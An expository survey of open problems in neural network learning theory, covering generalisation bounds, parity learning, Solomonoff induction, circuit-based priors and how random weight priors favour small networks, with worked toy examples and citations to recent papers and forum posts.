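# Open problems in neural network learning theory: generalisation, circuit priors and gradient-descent learnability

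## The three questions and the terms they use

A neural network computes an output from an input using a long list of adjustable numbers, called its weights. To train one, an engineer collects examples with known answers and runs a procedure that changes the weights little by little until the outputs match the answers. The real aim is generalisation, meaning accurate prediction on inputs that were not in the training data. Learning theory is the branch of mathematics and computer science that tries to say when a learner will generalise. The theory works well for simple models but mostly fails for neural networks. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) start from this failure, which is that networks train more easily and predict more accurately than the classical theorems would lead us to expect.

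### Why counting weights does not explain generalisation

The classical account of generalisation is a counting argument, and Boaz Barak (2019) gives a compact version in *Puzzles of modern machine learning*. If a classifier is fixed before n examples are drawn at random, the chance that its error rate on those examples differs from its true error rate by more than ε is around exp(−ε²n). But training uses the examples to pick the classifier, so the guarantee has to cover every classifier that training might have picked. If there are at most 2^k of them, the chance that any of them is off by more than ε is still small as long as k stays below ε²n. The number of classifiers that a network with m weights can express is roughly exponential in m, so the argument needs fewer weights than examples.

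With 50,000 examples and a tolerance of five percentage points, ε²n is 125, which covers a network of about 125 weights. Barak was writing about networks with millions of weights and training sets of a few tens of thousands of examples.

In a 2017 experiment that Barak reports, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained modern deep networks on random labels, and the networks still got every training example right. Random labels contain nothing to generalise from, so the networks had memorised them. This result rules out the explanation that networks generalise because the functions they can reach form a much smaller set than their number of weights suggests. Networks of the same kind predict well when the labels are real, and an explanation based only on what a network can fit can't account for the difference.

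Barak makes this point more precise with an example. Suppose an architecture can fit 20n arbitrary labels. Take n correctly labelled examples and add 19n more with every label reversed. Some setting of the weights fits all of them, so it makes no errors on the n original examples but does worse than chance on new ones. Other settings fail on the whole training set and still predict new inputs nearly as well as usual. Low training error is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. Generalisation depends on which of the many available settings the training procedure reaches, and on the kind of data.

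The puzzle is older than deep learning. A comment under Barak's post cites a 1995 note in which the statistician Leo Breiman asked, "Why don't heavily parameterized neural networks overfit the data?"

### A network on three bits

The remaining terms are easier to define using a network small enough to check by hand. Its input is three bits, x1, x2 and x3, so there are eight possible inputs and 2^8 = 256 possible functions from three bits to one bit. The target function is the one that produced the training labels, and the learner does not know it. In this example it is x1 XOR x2, which equals 1 when exactly one of the first two bits is 1 and does not depend on x3.

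The network has three hidden units. Each multiplies the three bits by three weights, adds a fourth weight, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 if it is not. The output step multiplies the three hidden values by three more weights and adds one last weight, for a total of 16. The network answers 1 if the result exceeds one half. In one setting that computes the target, the first unit computes x1 + x2, the second computes x1 + x2 − 1, and the output is the first minus twice the second. When x1 and x2 are both 1, this gives 2 − 2 = 0, as it should.

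The learner sees five of the eight inputs. The table shows the target next to a rival function that fits the same five.

| x1 x2 x3 | Target: x1 XOR x2 | Rival: (x1 OR x2) AND NOT x3 | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 0 0 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 1 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 1 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

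Training error is the fraction of training examples that a function gets wrong, and test error is the fraction it gets wrong on fresh inputs. Both functions have a training error of zero, but the rival gets all three unseen inputs wrong. The network can compute the rival with a single hidden unit holding x1 + x2 − 2·x3. A network with one hidden unit has six weights, so six are enough to fit the training data. The network with 16 weights is therefore overparametrised, meaning it has more weights than it needs to fit the training data.

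A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates that computes a function of bits, and its size is the number of gates. If XOR counts as a gate, the target has size 1 and the rival size 3. If the only gates are AND, OR and NOT, the target needs four, as (x1 OR x2) AND NOT (x1 AND x2), while the rival still needs three and so becomes the simpler function. For large circuits the choice of gates hardly matters, because it changes sizes by at most a constant factor, but here it determines which function is simpler. The rule "prefer the smaller circuit" is therefore incomplete without a choice of gates, and with five examples it can pick the wrong function.

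The parameter-function map takes each setting of the 16 weights to the function, out of 256, that the network computes with those weights. Many settings give the same function. In the setting given above for the target, the third hidden unit has no influence on the output, so its four incoming weights can take any values. Reordering the units, or doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing one, also leaves the function unchanged.

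Training normally starts from random weights, often independent draws from a bell curve. A weight prior is a distribution over the weights that is fixed before any data is seen. The parameter-function map turns it into a prior over functions, in which P(f) is the probability that weights drawn from the weight prior compute f. A circuit prior is a prior over functions that gives more probability to functions with small circuits.

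Bayesian learning starts from the prior and removes whatever the data contradict. For labels without errors, the physicist Ard Louis (2024) writes the rule as

P(f | S) = P(S | f) · P(f) / P(S).

Here S is the training set, P(S | f) is 1 if f agrees with every example and 0 otherwise, and P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that agree. The left-hand side is the posterior, which the learner uses to make predictions. Since P(S | f) is the same for every function that agrees with S, any preference among those functions comes from the prior.

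Functions on three bits illustrate this. Eight of the 256 possible functions are consistent with the five examples. If all 256 started with equal probability, then on each unseen input four of the eight remaining functions output 0 and four output 1, so the learner has memorised its data but can only guess on the other inputs. Suppose instead that equal probability is given to only the eight functions that XOR together some subset of the three bits (the empty subset gives the constant 0). The same data then rule out every function except the target, so the learner predicts all three unseen inputs correctly.

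Unlike Bayesian learning, gradient descent keeps one setting of the weights, θ, and repeatedly replaces it by θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, a measure of how badly the network fits the data, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from a random batch of the data at each step. A comment on *The Plan* (2025), a research agenda on the forum LessWrong, describes the Bayesian method as having to try every point in weight space on every example, and SGD as a local search, like evolution. With ten possible values per weight, the Bayesian method would have to try 10^16 settings even for the toy network.

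### Parity

The parity of n bits is their XOR, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. In the harder version, the label is the parity of the same k of the n bits for every input, and the learner has to work out the labels without being told which k. The target in the table is the case n = 3, k = 2.

Parity is the running example in this field because it has a very small circuit but is hard to learn incrementally. A tree of n − 1 XOR gates computes the parity of n bits, so 999 gates in ten layers are enough for 1,000 bits. Changing any relevant bit flips the answer, and knowing all but one of the relevant bits doesn't help predict it. Readers of *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, a forum post about work by Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob, asked whether a network could learn the XOR of 1,000 bits. The short answer in the replies was that Bayesian learning could but gradient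 descent could not. A longer reply tied the claim about gradient descent to the version of the problem in which the relevant bits are a hidden subset of the input.

### What can stop a learner

One learning problem involves a hidden subset, of any size, of 1,000 bits, with inputs drawn at random. A learner can fail on this problem in several ways that discussions of learnability often don't distinguish.

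The learner may have too few examples. There are 2^1000 subsets and each label carries at most one bit of information, so a learner needs about 1,000 examples to identify the right one. It doesn't need many more, because a wrong subset gives the wrong label on half of all inputs. Each new example therefore eliminates, on average, half of the remaining wrong subsets, and after 1,010 examples the expected number left is below 0.001. If the learner knows that the subset has just three members, there are about 166 million candidates and about 40 examples are enough.

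Having enough examples doesn't help if the computation takes too long. No machine will ever test 2^1000 subsets one at a time, but parity has a shortcut. Let s_i = 1 if bit i belongs to the subset and s_i = 0 otherwise. Each example then gives a linear equation modulo 2, s_1·x_1 + … + s_1000·x_1000 = y. Gaussian elimination solves a thousand such equations in around a billion elementary steps, which takes about a second. No such shortcut works for training networks in general. Barak points out that minimising almost any natural loss function is NP-hard, so no efficient method can succeed in every case unless P = NP.

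The third obstacle is the training method. Gradient descent may miss the answer even when the data determine it, the network can express it, and another algorithm can find it quickly. The standard example is parity over a large hidden subset of the inputs, because the gradient of the loss contains almost no information about which subset is correct.

A theorem about learning usually removes only one of these obstacles. Guarantees for Bayesian learning, for example, concern the number of examples, but they assume unlimited computation and do not involve a training method.

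### The three questions

Which guarantees proved for Bayesian learning carry over to other ways of training? A useful positive result would prove that, for a particular class of targets, a particular practical method reaches low test error with about as many examples as the Bayesian learner needs. A negative result would identify a class where the gap is provably large. Parity is one such class, so not all of the guarantees carry over.

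Which classes of target function can gradient descent learn? An answer would be a necessary and sufficient condition on the target, the input distribution and the network. In *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory*, Telgarsky lists a closely related problem first among his open problems, which is to find necessary and sufficient conditions for feature learning. Feature learning means that the intermediate quantities a network computes change during training, rather than staying fixed and only being reweighted.

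How does a prior over weights relate to what training finds? This involves two problems, which are to determine which functions the prior favours and whether training favours the same ones. A popular argument addresses both at once. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, by Lucius Bushnaq, Hänni and Vaintrob, discusses a version in which simple functions correspond to exponentially more weight settings than complicated ones, so they fill most of weight space before any data arrive. (Solomonoff induction is an idealised form of prediction that gives shorter programs more weight.) The argument comes from Bushnaq's slides, which he describes in the same piece as oversimplified and not rigorous. The other two had objected to the slides as soon as they saw them.

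### Two lists of open problems

Those objections grew into a research programme. Vaintrob leads the learning theory team at PIRAMID, a research division. *Introducing PIRAMID*, by Principles of Intelligence, describes the division as using tools from statistical physics to understand networks. *A circuit prior in NN-bayes* announces a talk by Hänni, who presents his and Vaintrob's theorem that Bayesian learning with neural networks has a circuit prior, for certain scalings of the weight prior and with other caveats. He ends the talk with a list of open problems.

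Hänni's *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff induction* is an earlier list. His ideal is a Bayesian learner whose prior favours Boolean circuits with short descriptions, and he proposes to explain other learners by connecting them to it. One problem is to find a precise setting in which choosing uniformly among all circuits up to a certain size behaves like that ideal. He suspects this is false unless the setting is chosen carefully, and the types of circuit allowed may matter. Another is to get from an actual network and weight prior to a uniform choice of circuits. The theorem in the later talk is progress on this second problem. Much would remain to be explained even if both were solved. Hänni expects most combinations of architecture and prior to generalise poorly, he does not know whether Bayesian networks do as well as ordinary deep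 learning, and he regards SGD as a different algorithm that probably needs its own explanation.

Simon and colleagues approach the subject through the training process. They list ten directions that they expect a theory of training to resolve within a decade. In the third, which is closest to Hänni's concerns, they ask whether deep learning implicitly minimises some precise notion of complexity among the functions that fit the data, and if so, which one. Candidates include Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that computes the function), circuit size and the overall magnitude of the weights. They write that, as of April 2026, researchers had precisely characterised such a bias towards low complexity only in very specific settings.

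Several of their other directions bear on the same questions. They want solvable models of networks that are both deep and nonlinear. The two standard solvable models are deep linear networks, which have complicated training dynamics but compute only linear functions, and kernel methods, which compute nonlinear functions but have only simple dynamics. They also ask whether a finite network is best understood as an approximation to an infinite one, and what a theory of natural data would look like. The latter was also one of Barak's puzzles, since something about images and text makes them easy for networks that struggle with parities.

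Hänni asks for proofs about a prior, without reference to training, and measures success against an ideal learner. Simon and colleagues ask for quantitative predictions about actual training, and they prefer an accurate account of the average case to a rigorous bound on the worst. Both programmes raise questions about circuit size, which parity already partly answers. An overparametrised network can fit a training set labelled by a large hidden parity by memorising it, and it then fails on new inputs. Barak's counting argument applies to circuits as well as to weights. There are few small circuits, so with enough examples every small circuit that fits the data also generalises. The memorised function therefore has no small circuit, although the parity, which fits the same data, does. This means gradient descent does not minimise circuit size on every target, and anyone giving a positive answer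 to the third direction in terms of circuits would have to specify which targets it covers.

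## Bayesian learning over programs and over circuits

Hänni judges a learner by how close it comes to an ideal Bayesian one. The ideal comes from Ray Solomonoff, who proposed in 1964 to predict by averaging over all computer programs. The proof of its guarantee takes only a few lines, most of which don't involve programs.

### The error bound

Suppose a learner predicts binary labels one at a time, assigning a probability to 0 and to 1 before seeing each label. If it assigned probability p to the label that then occurs, its log loss on that label is −log2 p bits. This loss is zero when p = 1 and infinite when p = 0. A learner that always assigns probability 1/2 has a loss of one bit per label. The probability that a learner assigns in advance to a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities it gives to the successive labels, so its total loss is −log2 of that product.

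Now take a list of predictors ν1, ν2, … and give them positive weights w1, w2, … that add up to at most 1. The Bayesian mixture ξ assigns to a sequence y the probability

ξ(y) = w1·ν1(y) + w2·ν2(y) + …

No term is negative, so ξ(y) is at least w_i·ν_i(y) for every i. Taking logarithms gives

loss of ξ ≤ loss of ν_i + log2(1/w_i).

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves the bound in this form for every sequence of every length, even one that an adversary picks. The extra term is added only once and accounts for not knowing from the start which predictor to trust.

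If each of the eight XOR functions in the three-bit table has prior weight 1/8, the learner's total log loss is log2 8 = 3 bits. All eight functions output 0 on input 000, so the loss there is zero. Each of the next three inputs rules out half of the remaining functions and adds one bit of loss. Only the target is then left, so the last four inputs add no loss. With equal weight on all 256 functions, the total loss is 8 bits, one for each input.

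Solomonoff's step was to put every program on the list. Feed random bits to a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. A particular program of ℓ bits then comes up with probability 2^−ℓ, so the fee for that program is ℓ bits. Let K be the length of the shortest program that generates the data. The source may itself be random, in which case even a predictor that knows it perfectly pays the source's entropy on average. Putting the two together,

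expected total loss ≤ K + entropy of the source.

The bound K on the learner's extra loss does not grow with the number of predictions. Labels without noise have zero entropy, so the total loss is at most K bits. The learner loses at least one bit each time it puts most of its probability on the wrong label, so it makes at most K such mistakes, however long the sequence is. A program for a hidden parity of 1,000 bits consists of a 1,000-bit list of the relevant positions and a short loop, so K is not far above 1,000. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, state the guarantee in another common form, in which the expected sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities is of order K.

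Lucius Bushnaq's *From SLT to AIT* derives the version for labelled inputs, in which each program reads an input and outputs a probability for its label. Most learning theory assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, but this proof makes no assumption about where the inputs come from. The bound therefore still holds if they change from pictures of animals outdoors to ones indoors. However, it limits only the total excess loss. If the limit is 1,000 bits and the learner has incurred 200 so far, it may still incur the other 800 right after the change.

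### Padding, and limits on time and memory

The weights 2^−ℓ explicitly favour short programs, but Bushnaq gets the same preference from a uniform prior. The prior gives equal probability to every program of exactly T bits, on a machine that reads its program from left to right. If the first C bits are a program that performs the task, the machine never reads the remaining T − C bits, so they can take any value. So 2^(T−C) of the 2^T programs behave identically, and together they have probability 2^−C. With T = 100, a 20-bit program has 2^80 padded copies and a 30-bit program has 2^70, about a thousandth as many. The mixture bound then applies with a penalty of at most C bits.

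No computer can run the unlimited version, because there is no general way to tell which programs will ever produce an output (the halting problem). Changing the definition would not help, as Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument shows. Sterkenburg gives a short form of it. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by choosing as each next label one to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable, and the predictor's log loss is at least one bit on every label. Therefore no computable predictor can have a finite total log loss on every computable sequence.

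Bushnaq's bounded version gives the machine a fixed amount of memory and stops it after a fixed number of steps. This makes everything computable, although the learner still has to run 2^T programs. For every program p that stays within the limits, the learner's loss is at most the loss of p plus the length of p. The learner is now compared with the best efficient predictor instead of the true source. If predicting the source takes more computation than the machine has, the learner does about as well as the best approximation within those limits, which may be poor. Bushnaq notes that good efficient predictors exist for many real problems and says he doesn't know why.

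A practical learner will at best approximate even this. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained networks on sequences generated by universal machines, so that the networks would learn to predict roughly as Solomonoff's mixture does. Li and Teng ask how much of the guarantee such an approximation keeps. Suppose the approximation's expected total log loss exceeds the mixture's by at most η bits on sequences generated by the mixture. Then the additional squared error, averaged over sources according to the prior, is also of order η. For a single source of complexity K, however, it can reach order η·2^K, and they prove that this happens for infinitely many sources.

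The construction takes an opening stretch of some sequence to which the mixture gives a small probability q, and replaces the η/q predictions that follow it with coin flips. This adds at most η bits of loss on average, because the opening is rare, but a source that always begins that way gets all the bad predictions. With η = 0.01 and K = 20 the penalty is already around 10,000, and for a parity with K above 1,000 the guarantee is worthless. For the first of the three questions, this means that a training method can be very close to Bayesian on average and still have no useful guarantee for a particular complicated target.

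### A prior over circuits

A network of fixed size does a fixed amount of work on each input, which makes it more like a circuit than like a program that may loop. *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory* (Wyeth and Sturtivant, 2023) defines a prior on that basis. For a fixed number of input bits, it considers circuits built from NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1 and suffice to compute any Boolean function. The procedure draws a size g with probability ν(g), for which Wyeth and Sturtivant had 2^−(g+1) in mind, and then draws a circuit uniformly from those with g gates. The prior probability of a function is the probability that this circuit computes it, so a function gains weight both from having a small circuit and from having many circuits.

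The appendix on a "Gibbs complexity prior" in *Leveraged Learning* (2026) weights each function by the size of its smallest circuit, without counting how many circuits compute it. A solver can find this size exactly for functions of three or four bits. The distinction matters when someone claims that a learner "has a circuit prior", because a function whose smallest circuit is large might still be computed by many circuits.

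Using circuits instead of programs avoids the halting problem, because a circuit has no loops and evaluating it takes one step per gate. A computer can list all circuits up to a given size and compute the prior to any desired accuracy, though this would take far too long for all but tiny circuits. Defining the prior also requires choosing a set of gates rather than a universal machine.

The trade-off is that a circuit prior penalises long computations. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) explains that an algorithm that runs for a bounded number of steps on inputs of a fixed length unrolls into a circuit whose size is polynomial in the number of steps. A 200-bit program that runs for 2^100 steps is simple under a program prior, but its unrolled circuit is enormous, and there may be no smaller one. Even fast programs lose some of their advantage. The program "XOR all the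 input bits together" is equally short for ten inputs and for a thousand, because the loop reuses its instructions, whereas the circuit needs a new gate for every additional input. Many functions with short programs may therefore have no small circuit, but every function with a small circuit has a fairly short program, because a list of gates together with a short evaluator is itself a program.

Wyeth and Sturtivant study a predictor that uses the smallest circuit consistent with the labels so far, rather than the full Bayesian average. Whenever this predictor is wrong, the smallest consistent circuit must grow by at least one gate, so a target with a g-gate circuit causes at most g errors. They also show that the number of errors cannot be much smaller. Hard-wiring a single exception on n inputs takes at most about 2n gates, so each error raises the minimum size by at most that much, and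 a target of minimum size g causes at least g/(2n) errors over the full table of inputs. However, the upper bound does not count the steps at which two equally small circuits disagree and the predictor has to guess, and their bound on the number of those steps is much weaker.

### Counting the circuits

How many examples does a preference for small circuits save? Count the circuits with s gates on n inputs, now allowing all 16 possible two-input gates. Describing one gate takes 4 bits for its type and log2(n+s) bits for each of its two sources, which can be any of the n inputs or s gates. If the last gate gives the output, there are at most

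2^(s(4 + 2·log2(n+s)))

circuits. For n = 1,000 and s = 999, which is enough for any parity, each gate takes about 25.9 bits and the whole circuit about 26,000.

Suppose the learner picks any circuit of this size that fits its randomly drawn examples. A circuit that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs fits m random examples with probability below 0.99^m. Multiplying this by 2^26,000 bounds the probability that at least one such inaccurate circuit fits all the examples, and the bound becomes tiny once m reaches about 1.8 million. With that many examples, almost certainly every circuit of this size that fits the data is at least 99% accurate, even though the learner has seen only a tiny fraction of the function's 2^1000 possible inputs.

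A learner that knows in advance that the target is a parity needs only about 1,010 examples. The factor of 1,800 between the two numbers arises mostly because the more general learner must be able to learn any other function with a circuit of this size, such as one that adds numbers, compares them or checks a password. This factor is modest compared with the number of functions the general learner rules out. There are 2^(2^1000) functions on 1,000 bits, and at most 2^26,000 of them have circuits this small. *The relation between tree size complexity and probability for Boolean functions* (Daxner, Genitrini and colleagues, 2014) traces the observation that almost every Boolean function has exponential complexity to work by Riordan and Shannon in the 1940s.

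The Bayesian version of the count holds for any sequence of inputs, not only random draws. Under a uniform prior over these gate descriptions, the circuit has prior probability at least 2^-26,000, so a learner that always predicts the more probable label makes at most 26,000 mistakes. Its average error over the first 2.6 million predictions is therefore at most 1%. Neither the count nor the Bayesian bound gives a way to find the circuit.

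### The choice of language

The bounds above depend on a chosen measure of size. In the three-bit example, the choice of gates decided which function was simpler. For large circuits, the effect of this choice is limited but does not disappear. *Simplifier* (2025), a paper on a tool for shrinking circuits, gives the size of n-bit parity as 3(n−1) gates when the only gates are OR and NOT and negations on the wires are free. For 1,000 bits, that is 2,997 gates instead of 999, which roughly triples the length of the description and the number of examples. Wyeth and Sturtivant add that the distribution ν over sizes is also a free choice, and compare it to the choice of machine in Solomonoff's theory.

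With programs, changing the language adds a fixed number of bits, the length of an interpreter that translates one language into the other. This overhead is negligible for long enough data. But Sterkenburg points out that for a given sequence, the ratio between the probabilities that two machines assign to it "can be literally anything", because someone can pick the second machine after looking at the sequence.

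Beyond the choice of machine, Sterkenburg objects that any probability distribution can pass as a preference for simplicity, because a suitable code gives short names to whatever the distribution favours. The mixture bound requires only that the right predictor be on the list with a positive weight, so it doesn't depend on simplicity. Every computable learning method also counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction for some choice of machine and limits, so saying that neural networks approximate it is uninformative until someone specifies the machine. Sterkenburg holds that every learner that can actually run has restrictive assumptions that suit some situations and fail in others, and that the useful work is to identify them. Hänni's programme partly meets this demand, since it calls for a particular class of circuits and a particular prior.

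Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam’s Razor in Supervised Learning*, had already defended a universal bias towards simplicity, arguing that it succeeds on all compressible problems. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, offer a different defence, but first strengthen the objection to such a bias. Their example is a function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers, with three known values: f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which sends 0 to 0. The function x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), computed modulo 19, also fits and sends 0 to 9. Each guess belongs to a family of only 361 functions, so counting gives no reason to prefer the first. Past experience doesn't settle the choice either, because a list of previously solved problems is itself a function, from problem numbers to solutions,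 and logic alone doesn't determine its next value, just as it doesn't determine f(0).

Their reply replaces simplicity with accessibility. A learner starts with a stock of information, q, which they call its information vantage point. It includes things like installed software, stored data and known programming languages. A method is accessible if a short program that can consult q produces it. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with a copy on the shelf can specify it with a very short description. The cubic rival above is inaccessible before the data arrive, because writing it down requires the numbers 4, 8 and 11.

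They then prove a bound for Solomonoff induction with access to q. Its loss exceeds any rival predictor's by at most a constant plus the information about the data that is in the rival's code but not in q. A second theorem shows that no short program can be expected to create much of this information, even with access to random bits. If a better language is already available to the learner, it is part of q, and the learner needs only a pointer to use it.

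No method within the learner's reach will do much better, which is a good reason to use such a predictor. As Ebtekar and colleagues say, the bound does not guarantee accurate predictions. It also ignores running time and holds only for the log loss, which lets a predictor hedge. If the learner must commit to 0 or 1, an adversary can make every prediction wrong, even though one of the two rules "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time. The choice of language is now part of q, so a comparison with networks still requires specifying what an untrained network's q contains. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest common computing primitives, and they leave open whether the bias of networks extends to all short programs.

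### Uniform choice among circuits

A network's weight prior is not defined in terms of circuit size. If it favours small circuits, the preference has to come from the number of weight settings that compute each function, as the preference for short programs came from padding. The first problem in Hänni's *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes* is the circuit version of the padding argument. The problem is to determine whether a uniform prior over all circuits with at most S gates behaves like a prior that favours small circuits.

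Almost every circuit in the collection has close to the maximum number of gates, because each added gate greatly multiplies the number of possible circuits. On 1,000 inputs, for example, the 2,000th gate can be any of 16 types and can take its two inputs from 2,999 places, so adding it multiplies the number of circuits by about 144 million. Functions that small circuits can compute can still get a large share of the prior if enough of the large circuits also compute them.

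Mathematicians have worked out when this happens for formulas. A formula is a tree-shaped circuit in which each gate feeds only one other gate and the leaves are variables or their negations. *And/Or trees* (Broutin and Mailler, 2015) unifies a series of results on random formulas built from AND and OR. If a binary tree is drawn uniformly from all those with a given number of leaves and labelled at random using k variables, the probability that it computes a fixed function f converges to a limit as the number of leaves goes to infinity. For large k, that limit is of order 1/k^(L(f)+1), where L(f) is the smallest number of leaves needed to compute f. With 1,000 variables, each additional leaf a function needs makes it about 1,000 times less likely. This is a penalty of about 10 bits per leaf, the amount needed to specify one of 1,000 variables. A uniform choice among huge formulas therefore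 favours functions that have small formulas. Daxner and colleagues prove a similar relation when size counts every node instead of only the leaves.

Large formulas for f typically come from expanding a minimal one in a way that resembles padding, for example by adding a branch that never changes the output, as in f OR (x1 AND NOT x1 AND anything).

These results hold only under strong conditions. If the trees have the shape of random binary search trees, in which every leaf is far from the root, the formula computes one of the two constant functions with probability approaching 1. The uniform choice then favours simplicity so much that it is useless. The estimate 1/k^(L(f)+1) applies to a fixed function as the number of variables grows, and its constants depend on the function. For a fixed number of variables, the proved upper and lower bounds are far apart. Formulas also cannot reuse an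 intermediate result. The parity of 1,000 bits, which takes 999 XOR gates, needs at least a million leaves as an AND/OR formula.

For circuits that do reuse results, padding works under one convention. Write a circuit as a list of S gates, each taking its inputs from the original bits or from earlier gates, and then choose any wire as the output. If f has a circuit with s gates, put that circuit in the first s places and point the output at its last gate. The other S − s gates can be anything, because nothing reads them. The share of lists that compute f is therefore at least

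2^(−s(4 + 2·log2(n+s))) / (n+S).

For a parity of 1,000 bits and lists of a million gates, the complexity term in the error bound is the earlier 26,000 bits plus about 20 bits for the output pointer. A Bayesian learner with this uniform prior therefore has nearly the same error bound as before, even though almost all of its circuits are enormous.

The calculation depends on counting gates that don't affect the output. A program can hold junk after the point where the machine stops reading, but a circuit has no such place unless its definition provides one. If every gate must have a path to the output, the junk has to go inside the computation, for instance as f OR (f AND junk), which equals f whatever the junk computes. The calculation then requires the fraction of all circuits of that size that have this form. For programs, the corresponding fraction stays constant as length increases, because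 each additional bit doubles both the number of padded copies and the total number of programs. For circuits, each additional gate multiplies the total by a factor that grows with the circuit, and the number of harmless ways to add a gate depends on which circuits the definition allows. Hänni raises the possibility that the equivalence holds only up to some maximum size. Bushnaq met a related obstacle when he tried to pad programs stored in a network's weights, because the unused weights cannot take every value.

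The bound for gate lists also establishes only half of an equivalence. It guarantees every small circuit a share of the probability large enough to limit the learner's loss, but some functions without small circuits could still get far more probability than their circuit size would justify. A theorem would settle Hänni's problem if it bounded each function's share from above and below in terms of its smallest circuit, for circuits in which every gate is connected to the output, and specified the values of S for which the bounds hold. A counterexample would be a family of functions with small circuits whose share, as S grows, falls far below what a preference for small circuits would allow.

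## When random weights favour small circuits

Hänni's second problem is to derive a prior over circuits from a prior over an actual network's weights. Padding might work here too. A wide network has many units that a simple function doesn't need. If the weights of those units can vary freely without changing the output, more weight settings will compute a simple function than a complex one. Two theorems based on this idea give guarantees for Bayesian learning, one for networks of moderate width and one that still holds as the width goes to infinity.

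### From a probability to a number of examples

The guess and check procedure draws networks from the weight prior one after another and keeps the first that labels every training example correctly. That network is a random draw from the Bayesian posterior. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) use this procedure in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* to work out how many examples the posterior needs.

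Let P be the probability that a random network computes the target function. The target fits every training set, so the search takes at most 1/P draws on average. A network that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs fits N random examples with probability below e^(−εN). With 1/P candidates, the chance that any bad one fits is therefore at most about e^(−εN)/P, which falls to δ when

N = (ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

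This is Barak's counting argument applied only to the networks the search inspects, rather than to all the networks the architecture can express. The sketch treats the length of the search as fixed, but the length depends on the training set. A crude bound on the length is enough to correct this, because a search ten times longer adds only ln 10, or about 2.3, to the numerator. The exact lemma has 3·ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ).

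The mixture bound for Bayesian prediction limits the total loss to log2(1/P) bits for a learner that averages over all networks. The lemma applies to a single network drawn at random, and it implies that bad networks make up only a small part of those that fit the training data. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that guess-and-check experiments become impossible in practice beyond a few dozen training examples.

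The number of examples needed now depends only on P, so to get a useful guarantee, we must explain why random weights produce some functions far more often than others.

### A narrow teacher inside a wide student

Buzaglo and colleagues assume that some narrow network, the teacher, computes the target exactly. The learner uses a student network with the same number of layers but more units in each. Nobody has to know the teacher's weights, or even its width.

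Every weight in both networks takes one of Q values, including zero. The prior is uniform, so each weight takes each value with probability 1/Q, independently of the others. Because Q is finite, a random student has a positive chance of matching the teacher's weights exactly. The activation function (the rule that turns a unit's weighted sum into its output) must map 0 to 0, as does the rule from the three-bit network, which keeps positive sums and replaces the rest with 0.

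For networks with one hidden layer and no bias terms, it is easy to count the constraints that suffice to make a student match its teacher. If the teacher has k hidden units, then k of the student's hidden units are given the same incoming and outgoing weights as the teacher's. Each remaining unit has no effect if its single outgoing weight is zero, whatever its incoming weights are.

Suppose each weight can be −1, 0 or 1, so that fixing one weight takes log2 3, or about 1.58 bits. The teacher has 10 inputs and 3 hidden units, and the student has 1,000 hidden units.

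| Part of the student | Number of weights | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the teacher | 33 | 52 |
| Outgoing weights of the 997 surplus units | 997 | 1,580 |
| Incoming weights of the surplus units | 9,970 | 0 |

The total is about 1,630 bits, while specifying all 11,000 weights would take about 17,400. By the lemma, about 11,400 examples are enough for an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, instead of about 121,000. With 20,000 examples, fewer than one in 10^60 of the students that fit the data are wrong on more than 10% of inputs, except for an equally small fraction of training sets.

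The teacher alone would need only about 470 examples, so silencing surplus units accounts for nearly all of the 11,400. If the ten inputs are bits, they have only 1,024 possible combinations, and 11,400 examples would be enough to list the whole function. The guarantee is therefore informative only when the inputs are real numbers or there are many more than ten.

The count also underestimates P. It includes only one choice of the three student units that copy the teacher, although there are about a billion ordered choices, a difference of about 30 bits. It leaves out cases where the surplus units cancel each other out or have a combined effect too weak to change the answer. The true number of examples may therefore be much lower than the bound.

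In deeper networks silencing costs more. A unit that copies a teacher unit must ignore every surplus unit in the layer below, and each of those connections is a weight that has to be zero. Write d_l for the student's width at layer l and d*_l for the teacher's, with layer 0 as the input. For any depth L, the theorem gives

log(1/P) ≤ [sum over layers l = 1 to L of (d*_l·d_(l−1) + d*_l)] · log Q.

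This is roughly the geometric mean of the teacher's size and the student's. A small change to the architecture brings it down. Give each unit a scaling factor that multiplies its whole incoming sum, much as the common technique of batch normalisation does. Setting the scaling factor and the additive weight of a surplus unit to zero makes its output zero, so units in the next layer can give it any weight they like. The bound becomes

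log(1/P) ≤ [sum over layers of (d*_l·d*_(l−1) + 2·d_l)] · log Q.

In their slides, Buzaglo and colleagues summarise the number of examples needed as on the order of the number of weights in the teacher plus the number of neurons in the student. If the student's width is the square of the teacher's, the two terms are about the same size, so even that much extra width increases the number of examples by only a small factor. The same formulas hold for convolutional networks, with the number of channels in place of the width.

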